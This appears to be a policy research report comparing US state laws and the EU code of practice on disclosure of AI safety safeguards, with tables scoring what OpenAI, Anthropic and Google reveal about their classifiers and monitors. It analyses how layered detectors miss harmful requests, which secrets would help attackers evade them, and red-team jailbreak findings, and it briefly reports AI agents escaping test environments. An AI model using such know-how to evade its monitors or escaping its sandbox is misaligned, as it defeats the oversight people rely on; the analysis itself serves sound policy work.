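A system card can also serve as the transparency report, so OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card is a test of how much SB 53 adds. The test assumes that the flagship's training passed the compute threshold, which is very likely, and that OpenAI relies on the card to comply. The table compares the eight facts for one safeguard, the two-tier misuse monitor, with the wording of the statute.

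| Fact | Did SB 53 require it? | Did OpenAI disclose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Arguably, in summary | Yes |
| Type | No | Yes |
| Domains covered | Arguably, for catastrophic risks | Yes |
| Products and users covered | Only general restrictions on use | Partly |
| Trigger and threshold | No | Partly |
| Action taken | No | Yes |
| Measured performance | Arguably, as a general conclusion | Partly |
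| Share of the work done | No | No |

The three entries marked "arguably" depend on OpenAI's own framework, which requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a "High" model. Adding them was therefore a step OpenAI took to fulfil the framework, but a few sentences might have satisfied the statute on this point. OpenAI could have written that it treated the models as "High" in biology and cybersecurity, that it added safeguards in both domains, and that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed them. The rest of what it disclosed, including the topical classifiers, the safety reasoner and the recall table, looks voluntary.

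The difference between companies' disclosures supports this reading. xAI's card for Grok 4.20 gives little evidence about filters, and SB 53 sets no format that would make a card like this provide as much evidence as OpenAI's. California's legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in the act's opening findings, but the operative sections standardise the headings more than the content.

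### New York and Illinois

When the governor signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, it required developers to put safeguards in place before deploying a frontier model. Michael Atleson of the law firm DLA Piper, in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, called such duties "fundamentally different" from transparency requirements. The state would probably have had to find out what the safeguards were to enforce these duties. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that an amendment signed on March 27, 2026, brought the act much closer to SB 53.

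Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The comparison below uses the New York Assembly's text of that state's amendment (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) and the enacted text of the Illinois law (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

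| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same topics | How it "approaches" the same topics |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
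| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Duty to name classifiers, monitors or probes | No | No | No |

All three laws allow redactions on the same grounds, require developers to describe and justify any redactions, and set the same five-year retention rule for published documents. Their bans on false or misleading statements are also worded almost identically.

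New York's phrase "in detail" may matter, because a framework that only promises appropriate mitigations would be hard to defend as a detailed account of how a company applies them. New York's law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can make rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could perhaps require a list of deployed safeguards without new legislation. The "disclosure statement" that large developers must file before operating in New York won't provide such a list, since it covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts.

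From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to check whether they comply with its framework and transparency rules. This audit has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Its report must assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material deviations from the rules.

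This audit could reveal that a promised classifier was not running, but it can't make a vague framework precise, because the auditor judges the company against the statute and the company's own commitments. The public gets a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of the company receiving it. State officials also get the redacted copy. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The developer must keep that version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

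Illinois also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would make it easier to compare many releases at once, but only on the figures developers include, and a developer may leave out recall.

### California's two audit laws

On September 9, 2026, California added two laws about the people who check AI systems. SB 813 tells the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one or undergo an audit. A company may still want an audit because it could matter in court. If the company faces a claim that its AI caused harm, the court can treat an audit performed to a standard identified under the law as relevant, though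 not conclusive.

AB 1405 regulates auditors more broadly. The official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry, due by January 1, 2029, after which unregistered people may not sell or conduct covered AI audits. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited. SB 813 requires designated organisations to report annually to the agency and the legislature on their own methods, funding and governance. Neither law requires anyone to publish what an auditor learns about a safety stack.

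### If federal law intervenes

SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Newsom's signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, presented the law as a model for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". Pre-emption was already being debated when New York enacted its own law three months later, as the title of Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) indicates.

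California and Illinois also let compliance with some federal rules replace compliance with their own, even when the federal rules don't override state law. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reporting, but this replaces only the state's incident-reporting duties, so developers would still have to publish their frameworks and transparency reports. Illinois allows a qualifying federal standard to replace its whole act if the standard also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in the act.

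## What does the EU code of practice require, and who gets to read it?

The EU requires developers to report far more about their safeguards than the US states do, but most of it goes to a regulator. Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable models on the European market. Their providers must assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, a French news report. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

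The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) turns these duties into ten commitments, which form its Safety and Security chapter. A company can follow the chapter to show that it complies with Article 55, although this isn't conclusive proof. Every signatory with such a model must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The cyberattack category includes making attacks easier for people to carry out, so the chapter covers filters that stop people from using a model as a hacking assistant. SB 53 probably leaves out many of these filters.

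### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta had declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

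Far fewer than 21 companies are likely to write Model Reports, because many signatories don't build models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

### What goes into the Model Report

The chapter gives eight examples of safety mitigations, including training the model to refuse, limiting API access to vetted users, and "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs". It doesn't mention activation probes, though the last of the eight is a catch-all for emerging techniques. Signatories don't have to adopt any particular example, but their safeguards must be appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Two companies could comply with very different sets of safeguards, so readers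 can learn almost nothing from a signature alone about which ones a company uses.

The Model Report is more demanding. A signatory must describe "all safety mitigations implemented", explain how they meet the robustness standard, and state their limitations. If a company runs a probe to reduce one of the four risks, it must include the probe in the report, whereas SB 53 would let the company omit it. The company must also describe each version of the model on the market and how the safeguards differ between them, which should reveal any versions with looser safeguards offered through trusted access. The report must include the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) and the topics the model should refuse.

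Signatories must report the results of all evaluations relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. They must test a safeguard more thoroughly the more their argument relies on it. For example, a company that considers a model acceptable only because a classifier blocks questions about biological weapons would have to test that classifier thoroughly, including against jailbreaks. Signatories must also compare the risk with their safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full ability. This gives the regulator an estimate of how much the safeguards reduce the risk together, but not necessarily of how much each one does.

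The chapter doesn't explicitly require companies to report thresholds or false positive rates. A high false positive rate is a nuisance to honest users but doesn't increase systemic risk, so a company could reasonably leave the rate out. The AI Office might then not learn from a Model Report on GPT-5.6 how much legitimate programming the cyber safeguards block.

Signatories keep further details in records that the AI Office can request. These records include a "detailed description" of the safeguards, while the Model Report needs only a description. They also describe how the model fits into larger systems, "explaining how software components build or feed into each other". For a cascade, this explanation should show which detector runs first and where it sends suspicious cases. Signatories must keep the records for at least ten years after the model's release.

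The table shows how fully each document should cover the eight facts. "Probably" and "arguably" mark entries where it is unclear how much detail a "description" needs.

| Fact | Model Report | Records on request | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Yes | Yes | In general terms |
| Type | Probably | Yes | In general terms |
| Domains covered | Probably | Probably | In general terms |
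| Products and users covered | Partly | Partly | No |
| Trigger and threshold | No | Arguably | No |
| Action taken | Arguably | Probably | No |
| Measured performance | Yes, where the safety argument relies on it | Yes | In general terms |
| Share of the work done | Partly | Partly | No |

### When the report is due and when it changes

A signatory must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market, redacted only where national security laws require it. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report has to justify releasing the model but doesn't have to include the full description of safeguards, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office receives that description.

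After release, a company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its argument that the risks are acceptable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish updating the report before customers get the change. The code defines a model to include versions with different safeguards, so weakening a classifier could count as such a change, though it probably wouldn't under SB 53.

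Suppose a company raises a classifier's threshold after user complaints, and recall falls from 95% to 85%, so the share of harmful requests it misses triples from 5% to 15%. If the Model Report relied on the 95% figure, the company would clearly have to update it. If the company had argued only that "robust classifiers" keep the risk low, it could claim that nothing material had changed. Vague wording would mean less work for the company, as it does under the state laws, but under the code the AI Office can ask for the details.

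Improving a classifier wouldn't normally trigger an update, so the file can also become outdated as the safeguards improve. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with a changelog, which should limit the problem. But they can skip this update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" haven't changed. The chapter uses "affordances" for things such as access to tools, and it is unclear whether the term also covers a new output filter.

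Signatories must also report serious incidents and provide a root-cause analysis that covers "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations", a detail that California doesn't require. The initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days, but the root-cause analysis can come later. The final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

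### What outside evaluators get

The chapter requires qualified independent evaluators to test a model alongside the company's own staff. A company can go without them if its model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and failed to appoint anyone suitable.

After release, the company must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable public version of the model, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator could run the same attacks on both versions and count how many the safeguards stop. The measure doesn't mention access to the classifiers' labels or thresholds, so evaluators might not know which layer stopped an attack.

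Evaluators may publish their findings, and the company normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The public could therefore see results that a company leaves out of its own summary.

### When the public gets a summary

Signatories must publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The chapter doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, and in practice the company decides first. A company could argue that the AI Office already has the full report, so publication would add nothing. Researchers could reply that they can't look for weaknesses in safeguards they don't know about, and that businesses building on a model need to know what it already blocks.

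A company does not have to provide a summary for a model that it considers "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The company must also foresee no materially different ways for the model to cause harm, and know of no differences, including in its safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. A smaller version of a flagship model might well qualify. For GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI would have to consider whether the lack of activation classifiers could materially increase the risk.

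If a summary is necessary, it must include a "high-level description" of the safeguards. The company may remove information that would make the safeguards less effective if published, along with sensitive commercial information. Unlike SB 53, the chapter doesn't require companies to mark or justify these removals in the published version. A sentence such as "we use classifiers and account monitoring to reduce biological and cyber risks" might be enough to meet the description requirement.

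Some signatories have published documents that serve this purpose or a similar one. One is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, whose capability tiers reveal little about the safeguards on a particular model. This is consistent with the code, which only requires a Framework to describe, at a high level, the safeguards needed at each tier.

Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has almost the same title as the code's "Safety and Security Model Report", so it may be a public version of the document Google sent to the AI Office, although the title alone doesn't prove that. If it is, Google chose to publish 217 pages when a short summary might have been enough. OpenAI's chapter on the GPT-5.6 safeguards would probably also meet the code's standard for a summary, since it describes each layer and gives some test results.

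### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. In May, OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not made a similar offer for its Mythos model after "four to five meetings", according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, allowing it to demand information, evaluate models itself, and restrict or recall them. Fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (AWP, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

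The European Commission moved to formal requests within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on August 26. One group of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release, and another covered copyright and training data. The requests are legally binding, and companies risk fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so the answers should be more reliable than a company blog post.

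In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The AI Office had found that the documents they disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

The Commission sent both companies more questions on November 6. It asked in how many incidents their agents had escaped test environments, and which of those incidents affected Europe (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026)). The monitoring question matters for deployed safeguards because OpenAI's and Google's monitors for misaligned behaviour read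 the model's chain of thought. The Commission received the companies' replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek.

So far, the Commission has made its questions public but not the answers. Its reported statements contain no new facts about any company's classifiers, monitors or thresholds. Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. In July, though, officials had said that both companies informed them of incidents before the public knew (The Financial Express). The companies may have reported the best-known incidents promptly and others late or not at all. Virkkunen suggested another explanation, that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

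A confidential file also protects the public only if the regulator can check it. Before the powers took effect, about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people. The chapter's lead drafters had recommended 100 staff for the safety unit alone. The Commission is building secure environments so it can test models itself (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). Until those are ready, it will probably have to rely heavily on what companies and their chosen evaluators report. Uuk summarises an open letter with a similar complaint, that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations.

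In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. The Act exempts some research activities, so the companies could dispute whether it covers incidents during internal tests. Even if the Commission wins that argument and publishes its findings, they may reveal more about the sandboxes around test models than about the safeguards around the models customers use.

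## Which facts stay hidden, and is the secrecy justified?

The table below uses the scores from the earlier sections to compare OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the eight facts. A company is marked "disclosed" on a fact only if it fully discloses that fact for every safeguard scored in those sections, and "absent" only if it discloses nothing about that fact for any of them. Google's column covers Gemini 4 Argon and relies on descriptions by commentators and news outlets.

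| Fact | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Little |
| Type | Disclosed | Partly | Disclosed | Whether a probe screens Claude's biology traffic |
| Domains covered | Partly | Disclosed | Disclosed | What OpenAI means by "higher risk use cases" |
| Products and users covered | Partly | Partly | Partly | Which customers have looser safeguards or none |
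| Trigger and threshold | Partly | Partly | Partly | The score at which a detector fires |
| Action taken | Disclosed | Disclosed | Partly | What each of Google's detectors does after a flag |
| Measured performance | Partly | Partly | Partly | False positive rates and results for each detector |
| Share of the work done | Absent | Absent | Absent | Results with single layers switched off |

All three companies are fairly open about what kinds of safeguards they run, but much less open about whom the safeguards cover and how well they work. The table leaves out two gaps in disclosure that span the eight facts, one about changes made after a card comes out and the other about safeguards against everyday harms.

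### The emptiest rows

None of the three companies publishes the threshold score at which a deployed detector fires. Readers would learn little from the number alone, because a score of 0.5 can mean different things on different probes. Customers and researchers need the detector's recall and false positive rate at that threshold, measured on a described test set. A company could publish both rates and keep the threshold secret.

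Coverage is harder to summarise because it can differ between the apps, the API, cloud resellers and customers with special terms. Anthropic, for example, has a new system for enterprises that want zero data retention. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Anthropic plans equivalent controls however these customers buy access, but they can choose fully automated review, which presumably means that no person reads their flagged conversations. Outsiders therefore can't assume that human review covers every Claude customer.

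Sometimes the developer doesn't know about a gap either. The 133 million contractor chats mentioned earlier came from roughly 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors, The Next Web reports. A flag meant for internal use had switched off both the biological-weapons classifiers and the logging, so reviewers could find the traffic only by going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen every message the contractors and staff had sent, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and red-teaming accounted for all but 62 of the rest. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and concluded that other gaps it hadn't found were now more likely.

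Changes to safeguards between system cards are easy to miss because companies announce them in different places. In its August post on alignment and security, Anthropic said it planned to deploy another classifier soon. Readers who followed only the system cards would not have known. The contents page of one Anthropic Risk Report includes a heading for changes to safeguards since the previous report, which is a better place to record them. But the Risk Reports give offensive cyber no chapter and no formal rating because it isn't one of the four threats in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as the blog rud.is (2026) points out in a commentary on the August report. This is a large gap, since cybersecurity is the domain in which Anthropic has changed its blocks most often from one model to the next.

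Everyday harms get less attention than weapons and hacking. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card reports how often the model produces harassment, sexual content and gore when tested without the surrounding safeguards. It forecasts, for example, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with Sol would violate OpenAI's harassment policy before any filter acts. The card's chapter on safeguards covers only biology and cybersecurity, so readers don't learn how much of this content reaches users.

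Anthropic describes what kind of safeguards these are, but not how well they work. Its report under the EU's Digital Services Act says that the classifiers enforcing its usage policy are Claude models, either fine-tuned or given instructions. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* adds that several can run at once, each looking for a different kind of harm. If a classifier detects a likely request for spam or malware, the system can change Claude's answer by adding instructions to its system prompt. A user would probably find this hard to notice.

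Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, a page of regular statistics, breaks down its reports of child sexual abuse material by detector. Neither company publishes such figures for biology or cyber. From January to June 2026, hash matching, which compares uploads with a database of known images, led to 12,614 reports, about 85% of the total. A classifier that looks for new material led to 2,018, and there were 193 other reports, for example about grooming. These figures show that a company can publish a count for each detector, but they cover only Anthropic's own services and only the material it found, so they don't measure how much each detector missed.

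### Why one recall figure can't reveal a stack's composition

If a company reports only that its safeguards catch 85.5% of harmful exchanges, at least three different systems could have produced that figure. The table shows how each would handle 1,000 harmful exchanges. The second detector's recall is measured only on the exchanges that reach it.

| System | Missed by the first detector | Missed by the second detector | Caught |
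|---|---|---|---|
| 95% recall, then 90% | 50 | 95 | 855 |
| 90% recall, then 95% | 100 | 45 | 855 |
| One detector with 85.5% recall | 145 | None | 855 |

The order of the two figures does not affect the total, because 0.95 × 0.90 equals 0.90 × 0.95, but it does affect how the system could improve. A perfect second stage would raise the first system to 95% and the second to only 90%, and the third has no second stage to improve. Two much weaker detectors could also reach the same total if either could block an exchange by itself. If each had 62% recall and their misses were independent, together they would miss 0.38 × 0.38, or about 14.4%.

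Real systems with different designs can also produce nearly the same results. In the January 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, a single exchange classifier and a two-stage cascade refused almost the same share of production traffic. Red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities in each at a rate of about 0.9 per 100,000 queries. Nobody could tell from these results which system had two stages. Compute use does distinguish them, since the single classifier needed more than five times as much.

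Four counts from the same test set would supply most of the missing information about two detectors: how many harmful exchanges both flag, only the first flags, only the second flags, and neither flags. If the detectors that catch 95% and 90% of harmful exchanges miss them independently, the counts for 1,000 harmful exchanges are 855, 95, 45 and 5. A cascade blocks only what both flag, so it catches 85.5%. If either detector could block on its own, the same pair would catch 99.5%. The same four counts for harmless exchanges would give the false positive rate of each arrangement.

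To get these counts, the company has to run both detectors on every test case, including cases that would never reach the second detector in production. To show which detector comes first, it would also have to publish each stage's recall and the share of live traffic that the first stage passes on. Anthropic published that share for its experiment on Sonnet 4.5.

Trained refusal makes the problem harder because OpenAI hasn't published how often Sol and its monitor miss the same prompts. Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology prompts, and the monitor had 94.8% recall in biology. If their misses were independent, about 0.3% of prompts would get past both. If Sol also failed to refuse every prompt the monitor missed, 5.2% would get past both, more than 17 times as many. OpenAI also measured the two on separately described test sets, so readers can't rely on even this range.

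### The case for secrecy

OpenAI's main reason for leaving details out of its card is that attackers might use them. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) criticize secrecy in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, a paper on what AI developers can learn from computer security, but they concede that hiding a well-built system's design may make its weaknesses harder to find, since attackers first have to work out how the system works.

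Secrecy may matter more for a safety stack than for ordinary software because a failed attempt to get past the stack can get the attacker banned. In its threat model for biology, OpenAI assumes that an attacker needs tailored help over many steps and that frequent refusals and bans therefore slow the attacker down. If each failed attempt carried a 5% chance of a ban (an invented figure), an attacker who failed 20 times would have a 64% chance of losing the account, compared with 23% for one who knew enough about the detectors to fail only five times.

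There is little evidence on how much such knowledge helps. OpenAI let outside testers see the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the classifiers' labels, and says this allowed them to probe weak points "far more systematically" than ordinary access would have. The claim is plausible, since OpenAI watched the tests, but it reports no comparison group. To measure the advantage, it would have to give similar teams the same time against the same safeguards and show the inner workings to only half of them.

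Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A design that screens traffic at a fortieth of the previous cost is valuable to competitors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want much more outside scrutiny of AI companies, but in *Frontier AI Auditing* they agree that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. Hall and colleagues are less sympathetic, noting that software companies made the same argument for decades and that the growth of disclosure doesn't appear to have crippled the industry. Anthropic also published its cheaper screening design voluntarily, so at least one developer judged that the benefits outweighed the commercial loss.

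Measuring each layer's contribution costs money too. With five layers, a company would have to run the same attacks six times, once with every layer on and once with each layer turned off in turn. Testing every combination would take 32 runs. A company that used 700,000 GPU-hours to look for jailbreaks could afford the six runs, but human red-teaming is harder to repeat because testers learn from each round.

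Safeguards also change quickly. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic warned that their effectiveness "may shift dynamically" as attackers and defenders adapt. Brundage and colleagues think that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Developers should therefore date every figure, but this is a poor reason to withhold figures, since a description that goes out of date that fast also soon becomes less useful to attackers.

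The most difficult objection is that publishing a measurement can make it less useful. Hall and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. Attackers could aim for whatever a published metric doesn't cover, and developers could tune their classifiers to a test set that everyone watches. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in computer security, where publishing how a system works doesn't normally make the system less effective.

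### The case against secrecy

Security researchers have distrusted secret designs since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system. The mathematician Claude Shannon later made the same assumption: "The enemy knows the system being used." Such a cipher still relies on a secret key, which its users can replace if it leaks. In a safety stack, the nearest equivalents of the key are the thresholds and the detectors' weights, because a developer can change them without redesigning the stack. By this analogy, the developer should be able to publish the design and keep the thresholds and weights private.

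The analogy with ciphers is imperfect, because a good cipher is secure against anyone who lacks the key, whereas every classifier makes mistakes that attackers can find by trial and error. But those mistakes exist whether or not the company describes the classifier, so they also weaken the case for relying on secrecy.

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, offer what they call the first rigorous model of the question. In their model, researchers who report flaws and attackers who exploit them choose which systems to examine. The first to find a flaw "wins" the system, and each searcher's chance depends on their skill compared with everyone else searching there. An open system costs nothing to examine and a closed one costs something. Each searcher compares the systems by their expected payoff:

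payoff = motivation × value of the system × chance of being first − cost of examining it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems are each worth 10 and the closed one costs 8 to examine. More people search the open system, so each has only a 10% chance of finding a flaw first, compared with 50% on the closed one. A researcher with a motivation of 1 expects 1 × 10 × 0.1 = 1 from the open system and 1 × 10 × 0.5 − 8 = −3 from the closed one, so picks the open one. An attacker who can sell the flaw has a motivation of 5, and expects 5 from the open system but 17 from the closed one.

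The cost therefore deters researchers more than attackers. Park and Park prove that with enough searchers, attackers are more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. Differences in skill don't explain this result, because their model gives both groups the same range of skill.

The model supports some kinds of openness better than others when applied to AI safeguards. Park and Park count documentation, bug bounties and promises not to sue researchers as openness, but a developer could offer the last two and still keep its architecture secret. The model also ends when someone finds a flaw, on the assumption that reported flaws get fixed. Jailbreak patches are less final. UK AISI expected more jailbreaks like the ones it had found in GPT-5.6, even after OpenAI's fixes. The result is also a proof about idealised searchers. Park and Park know of no earlier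 rigorous study of the question, theoretical or empirical, partly because nobody can observe what would have happened to a closed system if it had been open.

Secrecy also prevents customers from comparing developers' safeguards. For the classifiers that block users' requests, OpenAI publishes recall, the share of harmful requests caught, but not the share of all requests flagged. Anthropic published a flag rate but no recall figure from a comparable test. A hospital choosing between the two companies therefore can't tell whose safeguards would stop more misuse or whose would interrupt its researchers more often.

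Publication can also help the developer, though less directly. Anthropic didn't know about the contractor gap, so publishing more would not by itself have exposed it. But a company must compile a list of every exemption before it can publish one, and someone checking that list might have asked about the human feedback platforms. Hall and colleagues similarly value threat models for stating what a system does not protect against as well as what it does.

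Companies may also redact more than security requires. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had a copy of Mythos 5 review the August Risk Report before publication. The review criticized Anthropic for redacting one informative incident entirely when it could have published an abstract version. A model may not be a reliable judge of its own developer's report, but Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

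### Which secrets would help an attacker?

The table sorts the hidden facts by how much their release would plausibly help an attacker, starting with the strongest cases for secrecy. The ranking is a judgement, since nobody has measured the effect of releasing any single fact.

| Fact | Case for secrecy | Closest published example |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses and exemptions that still exist | Strong | Anthropic's contractor gap, published after it was closed |
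| Exact thresholds and detector weights | Strong | None for a deployed detector |
| Exact wording of a detector's policy | Fairly strong | None; OpenAI showed its wording to UK AISI |
| Recall on narrow topics | Fairly strong | None; OpenAI reports recall for whole domains |
| Share of harm each layer stops | Mixed | Anthropic's reports of child abuse material by detector |
| False positive and flag rates | Weak | Anthropic's 0.05% flag rate for Sonnet 4.5 |
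| Order of a cascade | Weak | OpenAI's two-tier monitor |
| Products covered and action taken | Weak | OpenAI's list for its misalignment monitor |
| Existence and type of a layer | Weak | Probes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| Record of past changes | Weak | Anthropic's changelog entry on Fable 5 |

The case for secrecy is weakest for the existence and type of a safeguard layer. All three companies have said they use detectors that read a model's activations, so attackers already have to expect one. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, describes Opus 5's probe and classifier in a blog post and says they closely resemble a dedicated AI security layer. If Google's probes were already running when it published the Gemini 3 Pro report, naming them there would have revealed little to attackers.

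A rival's disclosure doesn't fully settle whether secrecy is justified, because the same fact can be more sensitive at another company. When OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Luna has no activation classifiers, it told attackers which of the three models had fewer detectors. It presumably judged this acceptable because Luna is also the least capable. A company whose strongest model lacked a layer of safeguards would have a better reason to keep that secret, although its customers would also have more reason to want to know.

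The case for secrecy is less clear for the share of harm each layer stops. Attackers could use a detailed breakdown to learn which layer stops most of the harm from a particular kind of request. A single figure for all of cybersecurity would be much less useful to them, and outsiders could still use it to judge whether the newer layers add any protection to the older ones.

Companies can delay disclosing a fixable weakness until they have fixed it. Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and publish it after giving the owner time to repair it, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Anthropic similarly closed the contractor gap in April and made it public in August. Delay works less well for thresholds and policy wording, which stay useful to attackers for as long as the detector runs. Companies could still show these to a few outsiders under confidentiality agreements. Brundage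 and colleagues note that companies already share sensitive information this way with financial auditors and penetration testers.

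## Who outside the company sees the full stack?

Nobody outside a frontier developer appears to have seen all of its production safety stack, but several kinds of organisation see more than the public does. Governments run testing institutes such as UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers bring in private red teams to attack their safeguards. Specialist evaluators study particular risks, such as biological misuse (SecureBio) and models that deceive their developers (Apollo Research). Auditors, who would check a company's claims against its internal records, are only starting to appear.

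These outsiders' agreements with the developer largely determine what they may publish. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both government institutes as voluntary. The public rarely sees the terms on which developers share non-public information, according to Brundage and colleagues, and developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what becomes public.

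### What the testers of GPT-5.6 saw

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave UK AISI grey-box access, which lets testers see some of a safeguard's inner workings. The institute could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought, the exact wording of the policy, and the classifiers' labels in real time. It found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing.

Four private red teams started on June 3 and worked for more than a month. They also saw the reasoner's chain of thought and the live labels, through a custom API endpoint that mirrors the product. OpenAI doesn't mention showing them the policy wording. The teams looked mainly for universal jailbreaks in biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI reports that it mitigated everything they found before launch. It doesn't name the teams or say how many jailbreaks they found.

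The labels help a tester work out which tier missed a harmful request. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests that the model would answer without safeguards, and the stack blocks 85. An ordinary user would learn only that 15 got through. If the labels show that the topical classifier, the first tier, flagged 92, the tester knows that it missed eight and that the reasoner, the second tier, missed seven. The tester still can't tell whether the reasoner would have caught the eight, because it never checked them.

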